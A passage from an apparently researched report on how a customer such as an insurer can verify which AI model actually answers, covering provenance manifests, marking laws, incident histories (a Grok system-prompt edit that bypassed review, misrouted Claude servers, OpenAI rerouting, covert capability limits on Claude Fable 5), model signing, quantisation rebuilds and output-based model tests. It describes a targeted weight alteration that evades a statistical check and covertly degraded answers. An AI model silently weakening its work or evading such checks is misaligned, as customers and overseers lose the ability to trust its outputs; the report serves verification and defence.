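Five of the actions in NIST's profile deal with this kind of evidence, in addition to the supplier assessment that mentions "unauthorized changes". Applied to the accident diagrams, they could work as follows:

- **GV-4.3-001** suggests policies for measuring how well provenance methods work. The insurer could pass 200 signed diagrams through its own claims system and count how many manifests survive. If all 200 do, it can be about 95% confident that the system destroys fewer than 1.5% of them.
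- **GV-6.1-003** suggests measuring the success of provenance work with third parties, for example by incidents detected and response times. The insurer could count the provider's missing or broken manifests and record how long it takes to explain each one.
- **GV-6.1-008**, the action on recording third parties' changes to content, lists sources, timestamps and metadata among the details to keep. A chain of manifests would supply most of this if every editing program supported the standard.
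- **MS-1.1-002** suggests tools that analyse provenance, detect anomalies in data and verify digital signatures. C2PA checking software covers the signatures.
- **MG-3.2-006** suggests monitoring generated content in real time for departures from provenance standards, with alerts to staff. The insurer could set an alert for any manifest that names a model missing from its register.

The alert is the most useful of these for checking the model. If the provider's system fell back to another model and recorded that model's name accurately, the insurer would know as soon as the diagram arrived. The insurer would get no warning if the recorded name was wrong.

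### Legal duties to mark content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI generated them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July and, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, deferred the duty for systems already on the market. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, October 2026).

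A code of practice sets out how to meet the duty. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June and describes it as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code encourages online platforms to preserve metadata, but that it could be hard to decide who is liable if someone removes the marks from a deepfake.

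Article 50(2) is about whether AI made the content, so a mark can satisfy it without identifying the model. Anthropic adopted its text watermark to comply with the Act, and the watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved.

California's AI Transparency Act is more relevant to the insurer. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the act's first duties also took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to publicly accessible services with more than one million monthly users. The provider must embed a hidden disclosure in the content and offer a free detection tool. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable (Mayer Brown, 2025).

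The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it could apply to the insurer's accident diagrams if they came from a large public service, but not to its claim summaries. TechInformed reports that lawmakers are already considering changes to the Act. The Act also requires disclosure of the system's version, but this may not identify which model ran, because one version of an image service could route requests to several models. Large online platforms will have their own duties from January 2027, which CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarises as detecting standard provenance data, showing it to users and leaving it in place.

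### A correctly signed image from the wrong model

Suppose the insurer approved an image model called Roadsketch 2.0. During a busy morning, an engineer at the provider redirects requests for that model to the older Roadsketch 1.4, which needs less computing power. The signing software reads the model's name from a settings file, which nobody updates. The insurer then receives a diagram with a manifest that names Roadsketch 2.0 and runs every available check.

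| Check | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Pass | A trusted authority issued it to the provider |
| Revocation | Pass | The authority had not revoked it at the time of signing |
| Signature | Pass | The provider's key signed this record |
| Time-stamp | Pass | The signature existed by 10:42 that morning |
| Digests of the assertions | Pass | "Roadsketch 2.0" is the name the provider signed |
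| Digest of the image | Pass | The image is unchanged since signing, apart from any excluded bytes |
| Watermark | Pass | The provider's software marked the image after the model drew it |

Every check passes because none of them examines the weights. The manifest proves that the holder of the provider's key signed these statements about this image by 10:42. One of those statements names the model, and in this case it is false. The checks would also pass if the provider had chosen the cheaper model deliberately or had served Roadsketch 2.0 at lower precision.

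The signature gives the insurer some protection against a relay, because a relay that drew the diagram with its own cheap model could not sign the file with the provider's key. It would have to send the image unsigned or use another certificate, so the insurer should check the signer's name as well as whether the manifest is valid. The relay could still send an old diagram that the provider had signed, because a standard manifest does not have to include a nonce from the insurer's request.

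The signed name could also help the insurer in a dispute. If the provider's server logs later showed that Roadsketch 1.4 was running at 10:42, the insurer would have a signed, dated statement that contradicted the logs and that the provider could not easily disown.

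## Version names, change notices and providers' own reports of changes

Nearly all providers give their releases dated names, put a model name in each response, and post notices when something changes or breaks. Few also sign a manifest for the text their models generate. These simpler reports cost the customer very little and work for closed models, but they are reliable only when the provider knows what its servers did and is willing to publish it. In two of the four incidents described below, the provider did not know at first, and in the other two it knew but did not tell every affected user.

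### What each kind of report can reveal

A dated version name, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, refers to a single release of a model. A moving alias is a shorter name that the provider can point at a newer release at any time. Customers can "pin" a model by putting the dated name in every request, which guards against an unannounced upgrade. When the provider retires a pinned release, requests for it normally fail, which is inconvenient but makes the change obvious.

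Some providers also return a configuration identifier, a short code that changes when the serving set-up changes. OpenAI introduced one, system_fingerprint, in 2023.

| Report | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version name | Which release the provider has promised to serve | A new system prompt, lower precision or a fault in the servers |
| Moving alias | That the release may change without the customer's agreement | When the provider will move it |
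| Model field in the response | A reroute, if the software fills in the model that really answered | Any change to a model that keeps its name |
| Configuration identifier | That something in the set-up changed, and roughly when | What changed, and any change the provider did not link to the code |
| Changelog or status page | The dates and causes of changes the provider knows about and publishes | Which of the customer's own requests were affected |
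| Fallback label | That a different, named model answered this request | A deliberate weakening of the approved model |

The model field, the configuration identifier and the fallback label arrive with the response, so the insurer can store them beside the claim summary they belong to. Changelogs are written by people, who make mistakes. GitHub, a site for sharing code, resells other companies' models through its Copilot assistant. GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) names the model affected by a March outage as gpt-5.3-codex in one update and as "GPT 3.5 Codex" in the closing summary. In an update during another fault that July, GitHub (2026) told users that it was automatically rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex traffic but did not say where, so a customer reading it could not tell whether a different model was answering or only a different server.

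### Grok, May 2025: a new prompt under the same name

On 14 May 2025 the Grok chatbot was adding the widely disputed claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, said in a post that VentureBeat reproduced that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that answers people on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever added it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes.

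Users noticed the problem because the replies were out of place. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. CNBC Africa reports that xAI said nothing until late on 15 May, more than a day and a half after the change. Even then, xAI did not say who had made the edit or how that person had got past the review. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special access to information about who edited its prompt.

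xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change and comment on it. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Customers can compare xAI's published prompts from one week to the next, but these are only xAI's statement of what it runs. Someone able to bypass the review could also edit the live prompt and leave the public copy unchanged. There is some reason to doubt internal checks too. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another Grok controversy that February.

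No version name or model field would have revealed this edit, because the model was still Grok. A change-notice clause would not have helped in time either. xAI's post explaining the edit would have met the seven-day deadline in the US government's clause, but users had already found the edit by then. They found it quickly because its effects were bizarre. An added line telling the insurer's model to keep every summary under 150 words could have made it omit policy exclusions for months without anyone noticing.

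### Claude, August to September 2025: the wrong servers

On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming service with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September.

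About eight in every 1,000 requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted in early August. The errors clustered because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered someone, that person's follow-up requests were likely to reach the same server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

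Users were again the first to notice. Some complained of worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It gives several reasons for the delay:

- Its tests before and during deployment did not pick up the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.
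- Privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they struggled to find examples to reproduce.
- Two further bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other could discard the most probable next token, and it came and went with unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were on.
- The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When they spiked on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

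Anthropic did publish a notice on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began. It described two of the bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of posts on its status page, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. The notice would have met a seven-day deadline if the period had started when Anthropic deployed its fix. Anthropic also wrote, too optimistically, that it had rolled out a fix and resolved the routing problem. Its later postmortem gives 16 September as the date by which the rollout on its own platforms was complete, with Bedrock still to follow.

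Pinning a version would not have protected anyone, since the fault was in the servers. There is also no sign that the model field changed. A contract could have settled who paid for the bad answers, but the customer would still have needed to apply statistical change detection to its own measurements to find the fault before September.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It has promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and says it will run them continuously on live systems. It also says it does not usually publish this much detail about its infrastructure, so customers may not get a similar account of every smaller fault.

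### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026: a reroute visible in the logs

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex coding tool, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious hacking activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking tasks. At first, only an alpha version of the command-line program told users when their requests were rerouted, and OpenAI expected to add the notice to its other clients within days.

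*Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a subscriber found a model change without a notice. The user had been working with Codex since the morning of 12 February when it suddenly became slower and its answers felt different. In less than a day, the user switched on detailed logs and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the response's model field. The user later reported that the rerouting had returned even after an identity check meant to restore access.

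OpenAI rerouted requests as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity capability, but could not rule it out. Defenders use the same skills as attackers, so it is hard to tell a legitimate security test from an attack. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect only a very small share of traffic. However, it applied some checks to whole accounts, so a flagged user could lose the newer model for harmless work too. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

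OpenAI's explanation for the missing notices was essentially that it had not finished building them. A thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company's plan to add them to every Codex client. The thread also quotes a different rule for developers who use the model through the API (the interface for other software), whose requests would fail with the error code cyber_policy if OpenAI revoked their access over suspected hacking. For an organisation that has approved only one model, a clear error is safer than an answer from another model.

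OpenAI may have given customers general warning at launch, but this is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), as it stood in December 2026, says that OpenAI may route some requests to GPT-5.2. The post is dated February, but OpenAI could have added that sentence later. Customers who rely on such pages should keep dated copies.

A general warning would have described the policy without identifying the affected requests. OpenAI's software correctly filled in the model field, which did identify them, so a customer that stored this field and compared it with the approved name would have caught the first reroute. By April, users could see a notice in the product and the responding model in the logs, according to the practitioner's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). False positives continued, and one user had reported being flagged while reorganising an ordinary user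 interface.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a weakened answer from the right model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. For requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), Fable 5 would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

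The original card also described a safeguard that users would not see. It covered the development of frontier language models, for example building the systems used to train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves it in full. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness through methods such as:

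- **prompt modification**, which changes the text the model receives
- **steering vectors**, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- **parameter-efficient fine-tuning**, which trains a small number of weights while leaving most of the model unchanged.

It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

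According to Anthropic's documents, Fable 5 at first answered these requests itself, with its abilities deliberately reduced. Anthropic wrote in the original passage that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", and confirmed in the revised card that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The fallback to Opus 4.8 later replaced this safeguard. Some news reports contradict these documents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* report that Fable passed the requests to a lesser model. WinBuzzer describes the original safeguard as a measure against distillation, which the original passage treats as a separate category with a visible safeguard.

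Readers found the system card's passage on covert capability limits within hours of the launch, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting it. The launch post listed only the visible safeguards, as did a guide for developers published the same day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026).

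Anthropic said it limited this kind of work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. It also said its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a spokesperson also cited national security, saying the company did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips.

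Anthropic defended the secrecy on practical grounds. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. This argument is partly plausible, because some automated attacks do work by trying many prompts and learning from each refusal. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* questions why Anthropic did not then use the same method for hacking, which seems more dangerous, and points out that users cannot report a false positive they never see.

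Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It announced the change late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and revised the system card on 11 June, two days after the launch. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, while the API would return a reason for refusing them. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon had a request downgraded while checking the mathematics in a research paper, and said the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

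A change-notice clause would probably not have applied here, because the safeguard was present from the first day. The model field would not have helped either, since "Fable 5" would have correctly named the model that answered. The system card disclosed the policy but could not show whether it had affected a particular answer. To learn this, a customer would have needed a contract requiring the provider to label every response it deliberately weakened, and would have had to trust the provider to comply.

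### How labelled fallback works now

Fable models still switch to other models, but Anthropic now discloses it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the current rules. Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology, chemistry and frontier model development. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without passing them to another model. In its apps, users see a notice of the switch, and a label on the response names the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

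The practice has spread beyond Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 for some biology and frontier-development requests.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the insurer used a Fable model, a toxicology report attached to a poisoning claim might trigger a switch even if the employee typed only "summarise this". Plainly harmless questions can also trigger one. The day after Fable 5's launch, Understanding AI's reporter triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?"

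Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on themselves. Otherwise a blocked request returns a refusal. Bricken and colleagues explain how a developer can tell which model answered when fallback runs on Anthropic's servers:

1. The model field names the model that eventually answered, which may differ from the one requested.
2. A marker in the content shows where one model took over from another.
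3. A usage record lists each model that attempted the request and the tokens it consumed.

The marker alone cannot identify every response from Opus. Once an early request in a conversation has fallen back, the API may send later ones straight to Opus, and those responses contain no marker because no switch took place within them. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend the usage record as the reliable check. The usage record also matters when a classifier interrupts Fable halfway through a streamed response. The API keeps the text so far and Opus continues from there, so the model field names only Opus, although Fable wrote the opening.

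An insurer that approved only Fable could leave fallback off and handle refusals itself. If it approved both models, it should save the usage record with each summary. It should also check every part of its software that sends requests, because the fallback setting applies to one request at a time and a request sent by a "retry" button may omit it.

### Benchmark scores for two models under one name

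Fallback made it harder for independent testers to measure how good Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes how they dealt with it. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and included those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index was nearly the same either way, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

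In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step tasks, Fable's safeguards affected about 35% of tasks. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of switching.

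Anthropic's own figures also combine results from more than one model. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding through a command line, but in 20.9% of trials there was a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%.

A customer choosing a model from published scores needs to know whether the tester had fallback on and how often fallback was used. The customer's own acceptance tests should use the fallback setting planned for actual use and record the share of requests each model answered. That share can change even if both models stay the same, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

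## Signed model files and component lists

An insurer that has approved an open-weight model can check the model's files as well as the provider's reports. If the maker has signed those files, anyone with a copy can confirm that it matches the maker's release. Many models also come with a component list, usually called an AI bill of materials, which records what went into the model and the system around it.

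### How a maker signs a model

A model usually arrives as a folder containing weights, settings, a tokeniser and a chat template. If the maker signed each file separately, someone could combine files from two releases and every signature would still be valid. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that puts one signature over the whole folder:

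1. The signing software computes a digest of each file. It can split a very large file into portions and process them in parallel.
2. It lists every file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest with a company certificate, an ordinary private key, or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing service that ties the signature to a login such as a work email address.
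4. The software saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
5. If the maker used Sigstore, the service records the signing in a public log that nobody can delete entries from.

If someone steals the maker's login and signs a doctored model, the log will contain an entry that the maker did not expect. This protects customers only if the maker checks the log, and the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the standard tool, advises makers to monitor it for entries under their own identity.

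To check a model, the tool first verifies the signature and the signer's identity. It then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The insurer has to specify the expected signer. IBM, which calls its model signing experimental, signs its Granite models as granite.preview@ibm.com. A valid signature from any other address would show only that someone else had signed the files.

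The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) reports that since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's server software automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but customers have to verify the signature separately. A checksum can reveal a damaged download, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace both the file and the checksum.

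The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before the server loads it into memory, because someone could replace the file in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to check the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte, at every stage. At an assumed two gigabytes per second, checking a 15-gigabyte model would take about eight seconds, and checking a one-terabyte model would take more than eight minutes. The insurer's provider could probably run this check each time it starts a server, but not for each request.

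A signature can cover more of the approved configuration than just the weights. If the signed folder includes the file of recommended sampling settings, changing the default temperature in that file would make the check fail. The signature does not cover the provider's routing rules, a system prompt the provider adds later, or options that override the settings file. Some serving programs can quantise weights while loading them, which lowers their precision without changing the signed weights file.

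### What an AI bill of materials contains

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for component lists, grouped under seven headings: the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The entries for each model include its name, version, producer, licence, training methods, and digest. Numerical precision, the system prompt, and sampling settings have no separate entries, so the insurer would have to request them.

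A model's maker can write the list, a provider can write one for its service, and an outsider can generate one from public information. Under the guidance, the author should give a name and signature, and an author without access to the model file should enter the digest as "unknown". A reseller could therefore follow the guidance fully and still give the insurer nothing to compare with the approved file.

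Most public models lack much of the information a component list needs. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Their tool scored each list out of 100 for the fields it contained. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7, even though every list earned 20 points, before any penalty, for having the required basic structure.

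| Information | Share of lists containing it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

Nearly every list had the description field filled in, but almost always with a placeholder. Intended use was missing from all 97,940 lists, which suggests that the tool failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may have affected the results. They also measured only whether information was present, so a list with the wrong version number would score as well as a correct one.

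There is less evidence on accuracy, and most of it concerns documents written by AI. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that 54.17% of its generated model cards were entirely correct, and that the median flawed card had one section with an error. Most errors were mismatches between the card and its cited sources. The card for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 stated that the model divides sound into 80 frequency bands. That figure came from the original paper and did not match the model's settings file. In a much smaller test, *AIGen* (2026) produced 124 bill-of-materials fields for eight projects, and its evaluators rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good.

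Model cards written by people have gaps too. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected cards by hand and found that about 80% gave no information about specific training processes. It also found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing a significant gap between makers' performance claims and results in independent use. The insurer should treat a card as a starting point for its own tests. The most useful entry in a component list is the digest, because anyone with the file can check it.

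### When the signed model is not the one people run

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, often made by a third party, but the maker's signature covers only the original weights. The copy has a different digest, so users cannot verify it with the original signature. The third party could sign the copy, but a dishonest one could alter some weights before signing it.

An outsider could check the copy by quantising the original again and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether this is possible for GGUF files, a common format for running models on one's own machine. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable weight files. They chose one file from each of these and looked for a record of everything needed to rebuild it exactly.

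None of the 198 files had a complete record. For 148, the only thing missing was a record of the quantising program's version and the environment that produced the file, such as the compiler and type of processor. This is partly because GGUF has no standard field for this information, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards gave the program's release, but none named the compiler, the processor or the relevant arithmetic setting. These are failures of record-keeping, and some of the files can still be rebuilt.

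#### Why honest copies differ

The program divides weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short whole-number code. Each block has a scale, and multiplying a code by its block's scale gives roughly the original weight (some formats also use an offset). The program searches for the scale that preserves the most accuracy, and tiny rounding differences can change which scale it picks.

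Some processors multiply and add in a single step, rounding once, while others round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps two significant figures and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.44 becomes 1.4 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.04.

Liu and Tsai quantised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple machine and a Linux machine, using the same release of llama.cpp, the usual program for GGUF files. The two machines produced different files in three of the four formats tested, though each machine's own results were identical each time. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add step made the files match in all four formats. In the one format tested for quality, the change raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Other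 developers had already found the cause and proposed the fix, but llama.cpp had not adopted it by September 2026.

They then tried to rebuild files that people actually download. They chose four Qwen models from a publisher that discloses more than most, with two quantised files for each. Using only the information on the cards, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. Three details made the difference:

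| Detail | Where an outsider could find it | Effect on the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of each group of weights | In the published file, but not on the card | For one model, none of 23 quantised versions matched without it, and all 23 matched with it |
| Arithmetic setting | Nowhere | With the default setting on the Apple machine, 193 of one file's 335 groups matched; with the combined step off, all 335 did |
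| Calibration data, which shows which weights matter most | In the publisher's repository | Recomputing it from the same text changed 141 of the 335 groups |

With the right details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on the Linux machine and five on the Apple machine. The file that failed on both came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailored its code to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Both files tested from an IBM Granite model also matched on Linux.

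#### How much tampering could go unnoticed

If honestly made copies can differ, a dishonest party can try to pass off its changes as ordinary variation. Liu and Tsai measured how many changes a statistical comparison would miss in Q4_K, a common 4-bit format. In their main comparison, ordinary variation changed 0.22% of weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored code by one step typically moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far. They therefore counted the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

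The detection floor is the smallest share of altered weights that the test can reliably distinguish from honest variation. It was 0.02% in the main comparison, where the checker knew which two environments were being compared. It rose to about 0.2% when the checker had to allow for any of the five pairs of environments used to set the test's threshold. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, just under 0.2% is about two million weights.

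These figures apply to changes scattered evenly through the model. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers representing a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the statistical test did not detect the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. The test is therefore a poor defence against a skilled attacker, and they recommend exact rebuilding instead.

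#### Deterministic quantisation and independent rebuilds

The proposed remedy starts with making llama.cpp produce the same file on different machines by default. Whoever quantises a model would then sign a manifest of the inputs: digests of the original weights and calibration data, the precision of each group, the program's version and settings, and other components such as the chat template. Independent parties would rebuild the file and publish signed results in a public log, so the insurer could rely on their work without repeating it. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose an altered file. This can work at scale, since more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, rebuild identically.

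Checking a random sample would be cheaper, but it works badly when an attacker changes very little. If *N* is the number of blocks in the file and *m* is the number altered, this many checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

*k* ≈ (*N* ÷ *m*) × ln 20

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of the size used here. Finding one of 100 altered blocks would take about 810,000 checks, and each check would need the matching part of the original weights.

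Rebuilding cannot help if the original weights are malicious. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves badly only after quantisation, and an honest rebuild would reproduce the problem. Liu and Tsai studied only llama.cpp, mostly with small models. Commercial providers often quantise models with other tools that run on graphics processors, where exact rebuilding may not be possible.

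The insurer may not need a rebuild if it tested a particular 4-bit copy before approving it. It can record that copy's digest and require the provider to use the same file. A rebuild would show whether the copy faithfully represents the maker's model, which matters most if the insurer relied on the maker's test results.

### From the file to the server

If the signature check passes, the insurer knows that the files match what the publisher signed, whichever site or reseller supplied them. The check does not show that the running server uses those files. The provider could verify the approved file and then load another, or keep the approved file on disk while sending requests elsewhere. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif makes the same point about Sigstore, which signs stored model files but does not cover the responses a model generates.

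In a private deployment, the insurer can run the check itself each time a server starts and control who can change the server afterwards. With a hosted service, the insurer has to rely on the provider's statement that the check happened, unless the provider offers hardware attestation of what the server loaded.

A customer of a closed model cannot use signature checks or rebuilds, because both require access to the weights. The maker can still supply a component list, but the customer cannot check the entries that describe the weights. Even if the maker published a signed digest, the customer would have no file to compare it with.

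## Testing from outputs which model is answering

A customer without access to the provider's servers can still compare an endpoint's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. These black-box tests often cost less than a dollar and need no help from the provider. They are good at detecting a complete swap for a different model, but much weaker when the provider diverts only some requests or serves the approved model at lower precision.

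### The statistical problem

Cai and colleagues state the problem in terms of probabilities. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the specified model gives reply *y* to request *x*, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the endpoint actually gives that reply. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the provider is honest:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) for every request *x* in the customer's workload

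The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions of replies differ for at least some requests. One reply cannot show whether they differ, because two models can easily produce the same sentence. The auditor therefore collects many replies from each and calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions were the same.

An auditor can flag an honest provider (a false alarm) or fail to detect a substituted model (a miss). The significance level is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, often 5%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, so a test with 80% power misses one substitution in five. Judging a test requires both rates, because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but misses every substitution.

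### Comparing whole completions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared passages of text. They asked models to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, collecting about ten continuations of each from both the reference and the model under test. To measure how alike two continuations were, they lined them up and counted the positions where both had the same token or character. The test combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

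discrepancy = similarity within the reference's replies + similarity within the endpoint's replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two replies from the reference match in 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint match in 14, and a reply from one and a reply from the other match in 10. The discrepancy is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the same model wrote all the replies, the three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random piles a thousand times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If 20 of the shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.02.

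In simulations at the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the reference model. It always detected a swap between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. More than half the time, it also detected fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The auditor can use any prompts, so the insurer could run the test on old claims instead of Wikipedia.

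### Matching replies to known models

Model Equality Testing can show a difference, but it does not identify the model that answered. A fingerprint classifier finds the known model that the replies most resemble. For *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) selected eight queries from a pool of about 50. The pool included questions about the model's training, harmful requests (because models word their refusals differently) and sentences that mix languages.

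The software turns each of eight pairs of queries and replies into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small neural network condenses the eight lists into one signature, and the software looks for the closest signature in a database. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on replies produced under many system prompts and temperatures, so that the signature would depend mainly on the model.

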